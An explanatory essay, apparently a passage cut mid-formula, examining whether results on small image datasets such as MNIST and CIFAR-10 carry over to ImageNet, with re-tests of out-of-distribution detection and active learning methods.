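# Do small image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 mislead deep learning research?

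## The datasets, and what it means for them to mislead

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, learn the task from datasets of images that people have already labeled. Researchers train a network on most of a dataset and measure its performance on the rest, called the test set. A few datasets have become benchmarks, which research groups use to compare their results. CIFAR-10, one of the most popular, is a 163-megabyte download, while ImageNet takes up 145 gigabytes.

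Researchers often try a new method on small benchmarks first, and some stop there. A method can beat its rivals on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but lose that advantage on ImageNet, in which case the small dataset has misled researchers into favoring the wrong method. Grosse (2014), in *Which research results will generalize?*, singled out "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" as a kind of finding that probably won't carry over to new data. Xiao (2017), announcing a new dataset in *Fashion-MNIST*, repeated the usual defense of MNIST, that an idea that fails there won't work anywhere, but added that one that works on MNIST "may still fail on others."

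Finding out what causes this is harder than finding out how often it happens, because the large and small datasets differ in many ways at once.

### Six datasets

MNIST dates from 1998 and holds grayscale images of handwritten digits. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder substitute, made from product photographs from Zalando, an online clothing shop. The new dataset has the same image size, file format and number of classes as MNIST, so researchers can switch to it by changing only the download address.

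CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labeled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny color images. Krizhevsky created them with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, including airplane, frog and ship, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, such as maple, oak and palm.

The full ImageNet collection has over 14 million images, but in research papers the name usually means the 1,000-class subset used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition in detail. Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version with 200 of the classes and smaller images.

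| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Training images per class | Resolution in pixels | High accuracy, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | about 6,000 | 28×28, gray | above 99.7% (2012–13) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 28×28, gray | about 95% (2017) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 32×32, color | 98.4% (2019) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 32×32, color | – |
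| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 64×64, color | – |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | varies; usual crop 224×224, color | 82.9% (2019) |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracies come from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran dozens of published models. Later models have exceeded both accuracies. The Fashion-MNIST figure comes from *A Baseline for Fashion MNIST (MobileNet 95%)* (苏剑林, 2017), a blog post written the day after its author first tried the dataset, so it is a decent early result, not a record.

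ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes. Each image has 49 times as many pixels after the usual crop. (Recht and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 100, presumably counting uncropped images.) But ImageNet has fewer training images per class, at most 1,300 compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. So if a method does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet, comparing the two results alone can't show whether the cause is the number of classes, the image size, the amount of data, or the smaller number of examples per class.

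ImageNet also divides its images into finer classes, with 120 breeds of dog where CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs. CIFAR-10's makers kept "automobile" and "truck" distinct by leaving out pickup trucks. ImageNet photographs, however, often contain several objects from its list of classes, which *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) gives as a reason why even a person would struggle to score perfectly.

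Some pairs of datasets differ in fewer ways. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same resolution, source and number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and so a tenth as many images in each. Total images equal classes times images per class, so changing one of these three quantities always changes at least one other. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same resolution, number of classes and number of images, yet accuracy is lower on Fashion-MNIST. Xiao and colleagues ran support vector machines, a type of classifier that predates deep learning, on both datasets, and the best accuracy was 97.8% on the digits and 89.7% on the clothes. The content of the images evidently matters too, and the table has no column for it.

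### Why researchers use small datasets

The obvious reason to use small datasets is that they take less computing. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR Datasets*, estimated that training one strong ImageNet model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for several months. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but a fair comparison still needs many training runs, because each method needs its own tuning and each setting needs several repeats to average out luck. A group with enough computing power for one ImageNet run may not have enough for fifty.

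Small datasets are also convenient. Xiao and colleagues attributed MNIST's popularity to its size, which lets people check an idea quickly, and to the MNIST code included in every machine learning library.

Researchers also use these datasets to compare their results with earlier papers. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a study of methods for finding difficult training examples, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 partly because many of those methods had already been tested on them. The other reason it gave was an estimate that more than 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which would spoil a controlled experiment. (Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found only 5 errors, so the estimate presumably depends a lot on what counts as wrong.) *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a shared benchmark also spares poorer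 groups the expense of collecting data and reduces a complicated comparison to one agreed number.

Grosse defends toy datasets because they make it easier to find out *why* one method beats another. That requires varying one factor at a time and rerunning everything, which is hard when each run takes days. Grosse once worked on an object detector whose performance collapsed when one support vector machine package was replaced with another that should have been equivalent. It took a week to trace the problem to a difference in when the two packages stopped training. If such small details can matter that much, comparing two teams' large systems gives only weak evidence about the ideas behind them. I think this is a strong argument for using small datasets for controlled experiments, but it does little to support a paper that reports only a winning score on CIFAR-10.

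How common the practice is depends on the subfield. Among papers on model stealing (copying a model by sending it queries), *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counted 38 that used CIFAR-10, 21 that used MNIST and 18 that used Fashion-MNIST. ImageNet is not among the six datasets it lists as most popular. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) reviewed articles on learning from few examples and found that about half included experiments on CIFAR-10. Research on pruning (shrinking a network by deleting some of its parameters) often uses both MNIST and ImageNet. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) and found MNIST in three of the six most common pairings of dataset and network, but ImageNet in the top two. In research on visualizing machine learning models, *Are We Closing the Loop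 Yet?* (2023) found ImageNet in 17% of papers, CIFAR-10 in 13% and MNIST in 11.5%.

These habits are slow to change. Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers spread across datasets. It is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. The median across 133 research tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020, and their model estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. These figures include concentration on large datasets as well as small ones. Fashion-MNIST shows that a new dataset can catch on, at least if it has the same format as the established one. *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (Xiao, 2018) collected 247 papers from its first year. At one talk, an audience member asked whether researchers would now just test their models on both datasets and claim to have checked them twice.

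### Accuracy and baselines

Test accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. For N test images with correct labels yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, it is

accuracy = (number of images with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N.

This is top-1 accuracy, since only the model's first choice counts. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The ImageNet competition adopted it because each photograph has a single label even when it shows several things. If a picture of a strawberry and an apple is labelled "strawberry", a model that answers "apple" hasn't really made a mistake. The best 2019 ImageNet model in the table had a top-5 accuracy of about 96%, against 82.9% for top-1. On CIFAR-10 the measure would be nearly useless, since five random guesses out of ten classes succeed half the time. Switching between the two measures probably doesn't reorder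 methods much, since Russakovsky and colleagues found that both put the competition entries in the same order.

An accuracy means little without a baseline, the simple method that a new one has to beat. If the new method chooses which images people should label, the baseline is choosing at random; elsewhere it is often just standard training. What a paper usually claims is that the gap

Δ = accuracy of the new method − accuracy of the baseline

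is greater than zero. That makes the baseline as important as the method. If the authors tuned their own method carefully and the baseline carelessly, Δ is too large from the start, and its later disappearance on ImageNet says more about the original comparison than about CIFAR-10. Blalock and colleagues list several things that can distort a comparison even on identical data, including data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the learning rate schedule and the choice of software library. More than a quarter of their 81 papers compared against no earlier pruning method at all.

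### Four ways to fail on ImageNet

Suppose a new method scores 95% on CIFAR-10 and its baseline scores 93%. People who say the method "fails on ImageNet" might mean any of four things.

**Its accuracy falls.** The method scores 78% on ImageNet and the baseline 76%. Nearly every method scores lower on ImageNet, because it is harder. In the tests by Recht and colleagues, a ResNet scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10, a VGG network 93.0%, and a small AlexNet-style network 88.5%. On ImageNet, larger members of the same three families scored 78.3%, 74.2% and 56.5%. The scores fell but the order stayed the same, so ranking the three families on CIFAR-10 would have given the correct ranking on ImageNet.

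Both score 76%, so the method's advantage disappears. Anyone who adopted it because of its CIFAR-10 results has added complexity for no benefit.

**The ranking reverses.** The method scores 74% and the baseline 76%. Here the small dataset recommended the worse option.

A method that is more accurate on CIFAR-10 may need too much memory or time to run on a thousand classes or on large images, so there is no score to compare. That is a serious limitation for users, and it refutes any claim that the method scales. But it doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 results were wrong about which method is more accurate, because the advantage might have held if the method could have been run.

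The original conclusion was misleading only if the advantage vanishes or the ranking reverses, meaning that Δ is positive on the small dataset and zero or negative on the large one. A gap that shrinks from two points to one is harder to interpret, because one point is a larger share of the errors when few remain, and accuracies near 100% leave little room for any gap. Noise can also be mistaken for a vanished advantage. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy can be as large as ±1 percentage point.

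### Rank correlation

With more than two models, a single number can express how well two datasets agree on their order. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one dataset and its rank on the other. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means exactly opposite order, and values near 0 mean that one order says almost nothing about the other.

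Here are five of the support vector machines that Xiao and colleagues ran on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The kernel determines the shape of the boundary between classes, and C determines how heavily mistakes are penalized in training.

| Model | MNIST accuracy | Rank | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, C = 100 | 97.8% | 1 | 89.0% | 3 | 4 |
| Polynomial kernel, C = 10 | 97.6% | 2 | 89.1% | 2 | 0 |
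| Radial kernel, C = 10 | 97.3% | 3 | 89.7% | 1 | 4 |
| Radial kernel, C = 1 | 96.6% | 4 | 87.9% | 4 | 0 |
| Polynomial kernel, C = 1 | 95.7% | 5 | 87.3% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The winner on MNIST comes third on Fashion-MNIST, even though the two datasets have the same size, resolution and number of classes. (The gaps at the top are well under one point, so chance may have had a hand in it.)

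Across all twelve settings of this classifier that Xiao and colleagues tried, ρ rises to about 0.96. The best setting still differs between the two datasets, but six of the seven extra models do poorly on both, which raises the correlation. Rank correlation can therefore be high across a wide range of models even when a researcher would pick the wrong one from the top few, which are usually the models a new paper is about.

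### What each kind of evidence can show

A re-test runs published methods again, on larger data or under a fairer comparison. It is the most direct check on whether a claimed advantage holds up. But researchers often change the dataset and fix the baseline in the same study, so it takes some care to tell which change removed the advantage.

Controlled experiments are better at finding causes. For instance, Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrank ImageNet's pictures and kept every image and class, so any difference in results must come from the resolution or from adjustments made to suit it. But such datasets are artificial, and experimenters tend to try only a few methods on them.

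Comparing many models across several datasets can show how often rankings carry over in general. Re-testing a few results chosen because they looked suspicious cannot show this. The broader comparisons are much less useful for explaining why a ranking changed, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

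## Re-tests of methods for recognizing unfamiliar images

An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes will label a photograph of a guitar as one of the ten, often with high confidence. In open-set recognition, the classifier must label images of the classes it knows and reject images of classes absent from its training. Out-of-distribution detection only requires detecting that an image comes from a different source than the training data, so the unknown images often come from an entirely different dataset. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) treated these as one problem at different levels of difficulty, and most methods work for both.

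Either way, the classifier needs a score S(x) that is high for familiar images, and a threshold δ:

answer = the most likely known class, if S(x) ≥ δ

answer = "unknown", if S(x) < δ.

Raising δ catches more unknown images but also rejects more known ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. FPR95 is the share of unknown images the detector accepts when δ is set so that it accepts 95% of known images, so lower is better. If 3,000 of 10,000 unknown images are accepted at that threshold, FPR95 is 30%.

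### The main methods

The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of the network computes one number for each class, called a logit and written z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The score is the largest of these probabilities. This softmax threshold is the usual baseline.

ODIN makes two changes to it. It divides all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Then it alters every pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the top probability, and runs the altered image through the network again. This is meant to raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones. ODIN needs three passes through the network instead of one, and requires tuning both the temperature and the size of the alteration.

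OpenMax uses features, the numbers that the network computes at or just before its output. For each class, it averages the features of the training images and fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average. If a test image's features are implausibly far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers that class's score and adds the difference to the score of an extra "unknown" class.

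The Mahalanobis method also measures distance to the class averages. If φ(x) is the image's feature vector, μ_c the average for class c, and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

S(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix gives less weight to distance in directions where known images vary a lot. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape.

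All four methods work on an already trained network. The alternative is to change the training by adding background images that belong to none of the K known classes and teaching the network to give every class the same probability, 1/K, for each of these images. Outlier Exposure is a widely used version of this. Its weakness is that suitable background images can be hard to find. It's easy to find photographs without any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover a good part of what people photograph.

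### ImageNet and Places disagree

Most early tests of these methods used datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-100. Roady and colleagues used two large ones, ImageNet and Places-434, which has 1.9 million training images of scenes. They trained a ResNet-18 on half the classes of each dataset and tested it on three kinds of unknown image. From easiest to hardest, these were random noise, images from the other dataset (excluding 18 classes that the two share), and images from the half of the classes that the network had never seen. Each test had 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images. The team tuned every method on noise alone, so that none gained an advantage from seeing the real test images.

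The table gives AUROC on the two harder tests. A one-class SVM, included for comparison, draws a single boundary around the features of all known images.

| Method | ImageNet, other dataset | ImageNet, unseen classes | Places, other dataset | Places, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| ODIN | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| OpenMax | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
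| One-class SVM | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Softmax threshold, background class | 0.910 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.600 |
| ODIN, background class | 0.957 | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.643 |

On ImageNet, training with a background class raised ODIN's score by 0.051 on the cross-dataset test but by only 0.004 on the unseen classes. Roady and colleagues concluded that such training adds complexity for little benefit on large datasets. (Another change to training, which gives each class its own yes-or-no output, lowered ODIN's score on the unseen classes to 0.740.)

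But dataset size can't explain why the benefit nearly disappeared on the harder test, because the results on both tests come from the same ImageNet network and the same training images. The network's background images came from Places, as did the unknown images in the cross-dataset test, so it had already trained on very similar pictures. The journal version, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), says in its abstract that the value of such training is "less evident" with advanced scoring methods. It also lists the finding that the benefit of a background class depends heavily on how that class relates to the known and unknown images.

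Among the five methods with standard training, the ranking on Places' hardest test nearly reverses the ranking on ImageNet's, with a rank correlation of −0.9. ODIN, the best method on ImageNet, scored 0.474 on Places' unseen classes, which is worse than guessing, and Mahalanobis distance went from last to first. Roady and colleagues point out that methods based on the network's output probabilities do badly when the classifier itself is inaccurate, and their classifier was right 78% of the time on ImageNet but only 55% on Places. Whatever the reason, no small dataset could have predicted the rankings on both of these large datasets.

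The study also didn't check what results on a small dataset would have predicted. It used MNIST only to plot each method's decision boundaries, with Fashion-MNIST as the unknown images. Any contrast with small datasets therefore rests on earlier papers, which used other networks and other tuning. The Mahalanobis comparison is also limited because the original method combined distances from several layers and calibrated them using some outliers. Roady and colleagues kept only the last layer to avoid giving the method that help, so its poor score on ImageNet doesn't fully reflect the published method's performance.

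### Outlier Exposure on larger tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested the same methods on small and large benchmarks. On the small benchmarks, Outlier Exposure was well ahead of standard training. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other datasets as the unknowns, its average AUROC was 0.986, against 0.944. Its average was also higher in tests with unseen classes (0.936 against 0.903), although it was slightly behind on the Tiny ImageNet version (0.802 against 0.813).

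For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. Averaged over ten tests, standard training scored 0.827, while Outlier Exposure scored about 0.79 with Places and lower with YFCC15M. They say Outlier Exposure struggles to scale.

That average hides a lot, however. Two of the ten tests ask the detector to flag corrupted photographs or artistic renderings of classes it already knows. Six use fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, which are much narrower than ImageNet. Only two test for new classes on ImageNet itself:

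| Training | ImageNet, easy new classes | ImageNet, hard new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.803 | 0.751 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 0.824 | 0.756 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 0.794 | 0.726 |

With Places as the source of outliers, the advantage shrinks but remains, and with YFCC15M the ranking reverses. The biggest drops are on other tests, such as the easier bird test, where the score falls from 0.883 to 0.792 with Places.

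Wang and colleagues argue that Outlier Exposure works when its training outliers resemble the unknown images in the test. They measured the distance in feature space between the two sets, and detection got worse as the distance grew. They also replaced the usual 300,000 random outlier images for CIFAR-10 with YFCC15M, and the results got worse. This is close to a controlled experiment, since only the outliers changed and the set of known classes stayed small. I find it more convincing than the comparison between scales. Size may still matter indirectly, because suitable outliers are harder to find for a dataset with many classes.

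The same study recommends scoring with the largest logit, without applying softmax, as a rule that works on both small and large datasets. On CIFAR-10, this raises the average score from 0.934 to 0.944. On the hard ImageNet classes, it has almost no advantage, scoring 0.7505 against 0.7501 for the softmax threshold. Its advantage on large datasets comes mostly from detecting altered images of known classes, such as the artistic renderings, where it scores 0.867 against 0.805.

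### Forty methods on CIFAR and ImageNet

The broadest comparison is *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which covers about 40 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, full ImageNet, and a 200-class subset called ImageNet-200. "Near" tests use unknown images that are hard to tell from the known ones, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network. "Far" tests use easier ones, such as digits or textures. The table shows AUROC for seven methods that work on an already trained network. Three of them have not been described yet. Nearest neighbors scores an image by its distance to the closest training images, ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, and ASH deletes most of the values in a late layer.

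| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.619 | 0.554 | 0.897 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.930 | 0.902 |
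| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.819 | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.957 |

CIFAR-10 is misleading here. Of these methods, nearest neighbors is best on CIFAR-10's near tests, while ASH is best on ImageNet's. Someone who chose nearest neighbors over the softmax threshold because it scored 0.026 higher on CIFAR-10 would score 0.049 lower on ImageNet, and would also have rejected ASH.

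Nineteen methods of this type have scores on all the datasets. The rank correlation between their near-test scores is only about 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.53 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and 0.83 for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for everything else, so the change of network can't explain why the rankings differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Going from 200 to 1,000 ImageNet classes seems to change the ranking less than switching from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-200 does. But ImageNet-200 and ImageNet share the same sets of unknown images, which must account for some of their agreement. Other researchers have tested the effect of class count more directly, by raising it from 50 to 1,000.

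By contrast, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance already do worse than the softmax threshold on CIFAR-10's near tests, so a fair trial on CIFAR-10 would have given no reason to recommend them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original experiments for both methods used test images, including the unknown ones, to tune settings. OpenOOD uses separate images for tuning. The methods' original advantage was probably inflated, which would explain some of their apparent failure to scale.

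Methods that change the training also look better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. LogitNorm, which stops the network from becoming more confident just by making all its logits larger, scores 0.923 on CIFAR-10's near tests, and RotPred, which also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated, scores 0.927. On ImageNet they score 0.746 and 0.765, close to the baseline's 0.760. The comparison may not be fair, though, because the networks were trained differently. On CIFAR-10 the team trained each network from scratch three times. On ImageNet it used published networks where it could, and otherwise trained a standard network for 30 more rounds with the new method. LogitNorm still clearly beats the baseline on ImageNet's far tests, by 0.915 to 0.852.

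On the near tests, Outlier Exposure beats the softmax threshold by 0.068 for CIFAR-10, 0.080 for CIFAR-100 and 0.015 for ImageNet-200. Its lead grew from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which suggests that a larger number of classes isn't enough to spoil the method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good CIFAR-100 result to training outliers that resemble the Tiny ImageNet images in the test, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation. Zhang's team reports no result for the full ImageNet because it couldn't easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

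A ranking on ImageNet can also mislead readers who plan to use a different network. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, perform much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

### Are the unknown images really unknown?

An obvious objection to all these ImageNet results is that many of the "unknown" test images contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the popular test sets. They found objects from ImageNet's classes in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which supplied Wang and colleagues' new ImageNet classes, the figures were 53.4% for the easy half and 41.6% for the hard half. Some classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an object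 from an ImageNet class happens to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife.

This can make a real advantage look small. Suppose a share c of the unknown images are really known, and that the detector scores them like any other known image. If its true AUROC is A, the measured value is

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 0.5.

With c = 0.416, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.73, and a lead of 0.020 over the baseline shrinks to about 0.012. The order of the methods stays the same under this assumption, but it can change if one detector is better than another at recognizing the known objects, because the test counts its correct answers as mistakes. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer lost credit for confidently recognizing a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside a desert road, while a weaker ResNet-50 gained credit because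 it missed the pole.

Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the softmax threshold and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, the better of the two methods.

The objection is sound, and it casts doubt especially on small differences, including the near-ties between scoring rules on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. But it doesn't explain why some methods did badly. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set, NINCO, of 5,879 individually inspected images. Many detectors still failed to beat the softmax threshold consistently on it, and with a vision transformer, nearest neighbors did much worse than the threshold. The reversal between nearest neighbors and ASH also appears in OpenOOD's far tests, and two of the three sets of unknown images in ImageNet's far tests have little contamination (2.5% and 4.9%).

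Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, raise the separate problem that some unknown images may be undetectable in principle. A classifier learns to detect the differences that separate its classes and to ignore the rest. In their simplest mathematical model, a classifier with k classes is sensitive to at most k − 1 directions of variation, so at most 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. ImageNet has separate classes for dog breeds and CIFAR-10 doesn't, so an unseen breed is a reasonable test for a network trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on CIFAR-10. If this is right, tests on the two datasets partly measure different abilities, and there's no strong reason to expect the same method to perform best on both.

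### What leads in 2025 and 2026

Mahalanobis distance came last on ImageNet's unseen classes in 2019 but has since become one of the best methods there. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied why it works with some networks and not others. On NINCO it had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer, but 58.2% with a SwinV2 network that was more accurate as a classifier. The lengths of the SwinV2 network's feature vectors varied far more than the method's bell-shaped distributions allow, so images with short vectors passed as familiar regardless of their content. Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances, which takes one line of code. This reduced errors consistently across 44 ImageNet networks and also helped on CIFAR. The method's earlier trouble on ImageNet was therefore at least partly due to a fixable flaw.

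The most recent large comparison is *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 21 detectors on eight networks. Its unknown images were 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. For six of the eight networks, the detector with the lowest FPR95 was a Mahalanobis variant with rescaled features. The best rates still ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%, so every combination accepted most of the unknown images. The lead over the runner-up was often small. With a ResNet-50 it was 2.1 points, while the margin of error on a single rate is nearly 4 points. The best detector sometimes changed on other test sets. With one strong network, a rescaled Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO, with an FPR95 of 16.9%, but a different detector, NECO, was best on ImageNet-OOD.

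Models that compare images with written labels did better on the new test if they also had a list of things outside ImageNet's classes. As with Outlier Exposure, the choice of outliers mattered most. With words from a general dictionary, chosen to be far from every ImageNet class, the average FPR95 over eight models was 74.6%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list things closely related to each class, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best model reached 51.3%. The average was 13.8% when the list included the correct names of the unknown objects, which no real user would have.

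## Re-tests of active learning

An out-of-distribution detector uses a classifier's low confidence as a reason to reject an image. Active learning uses it as a reason to ask a person what the image shows. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, since labeling takes people's time and, in fields such as medical imaging, experts' time. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. People label a small set of randomly chosen images.
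2. A network trains on all the images labeled so far.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of images from the unlabeled pool.
4. People label the batch, and the loop returns to step 2 until the labeling budget runs out.

To test an active learning rule, researchers hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal only those of the images the rule picks. The baseline is random selection.

### The selection rules

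The simplest rules select images the network is unsure about. Least confidence picks the images whose highest class probability, p₁, is lowest. Margin selection picks those with the smallest gap, p₁ − p₂, between the two highest probabilities. These rules can pick different images. If one image gets 0.50 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", and another gets 0.40 for "cat" and 0.10 for each of six other classes, margin selection picks the first and least confidence picks the second. Entropy selection uses all the probabilities and picks the images with the highest −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

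Coreset selection ignores confidence and tries to cover the whole pool. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and L is the set of labeled images, it tries to minimize

max over x of ( min over l in L of ‖φ(x) − φ(l)‖ ),

which is the distance from the most isolated image to its nearest labeled one. Finding the best set is impractical, so most implementations repeatedly add whichever image is farthest from everything chosen so far.

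BADGE combines both ideas. For each image, it treats the network's best guess as the correct label and computes the gradient of the last layer, which is the direction and amount that the layer's weights would change. Uncertain images have large gradients. BADGE picks a batch whose gradients are large and point in different directions, which avoids near-duplicates.

VAAL trains two extra networks. One compresses images into short codes, and the other learns to distinguish the codes of labeled images from those of unlabeled ones. VAAL then picks the images that the second network most confidently classifies as unlabeled.

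### ImageNet with self-supervised pretraining

Most research on these rules used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Emam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale*, tested whether the results held on ImageNet. They started with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns features from images without labels. With labels for 25% of ImageNet, random selection alone gave 50% accuracy. Replacing it with VAAL added 1.5 points, while combining it with pretraining added more than 16. A selection rule is therefore worth using only if it still improves accuracy after pretraining.

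On ImageNet, the team started a ResNet-50 with labels for 30,000 randomly chosen images and added 10,000 labels in each round. They ran each experiment three times. In one version, they fine-tuned the whole network after each round, starting again from the pretrained weights. In the other, they trained only the last layer and froze the rest, as companies often do when several products share one network.

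When the whole network was fine-tuned, three rules clearly beat random selection: margin selection, a version of BADGE that needs less computation, and MASE, which the team devised and which picks the images closest to any boundary between classes. When only the last layer was trained, just one of the existing rules beat random selection, and only by a small margin. Emam and colleagues concluded that performance on small datasets is not representative of performance on ImageNet.

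Their own CIFAR-10 experiment complicates that conclusion. It also used self-supervised pretraining, and coreset selection again did worse than random selection. So for this rule, CIFAR-10 did predict the ImageNet result once the training was similar. On CIFAR-10 they used only full fine-tuning, so the study has no small-dataset comparison for the worst ImageNet results, which came from training only the last layer. The standard versions of coreset and BADGE also needed too much computation for ImageNet, so the team split the images into ten random parts and ran the rules on each part separately, which may have reduced the rules' accuracy somewhat.

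### Too many images of some classes

Emam and colleagues propose class imbalance as the explanation. ImageNet's classes differ a lot in difficulty, so a rule that selects difficult images will keep picking from the same classes and take almost none from others. They measured the imbalance by dividing the number of labels in the most-sampled class by the number in the least-sampled one. For the confidence rule, which had the lowest accuracy with last-layer training, the ratio was close to 12 after one round.

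Some imbalance is unavoidable with so many classes. If someone picks 40,000 images at random from 1,000 equally common classes, the average class gets 40, but the largest will get about 60 and the smallest about 20, a ratio of 3. For 2,000 random images from ten classes, the ratio would be only about 1.2. The confidence rule's ratio of 12 is still far higher than random selection would produce.

To test the explanation, the team wrote a rule that uses the hidden labels to add the same number of random images from every class. The rule beat ordinary random selection by about 6 points in every round with last-layer training, but had no advantage with full fine-tuning.

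A further experiment used an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest. With minor exceptions, the selection rules that chose more balanced batches produced more accurate models, and the rule that used the hidden labels did best. CIFAR-10 is a small dataset of tiny pictures, so the link between balance and accuracy doesn't require a million images or high resolution. But the experiment changed the proportions of the classes and kept their number at ten, so it can't show that having 1,000 classes causes the trouble on ImageNet.

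BASE, the team's remedy, selects images near class boundaries but does so separately for each class. If the last layer gives class k the logit zₖ = wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ, the distance from an image predicted as class a to the boundary with class c is

d = (z_a − z_c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖.

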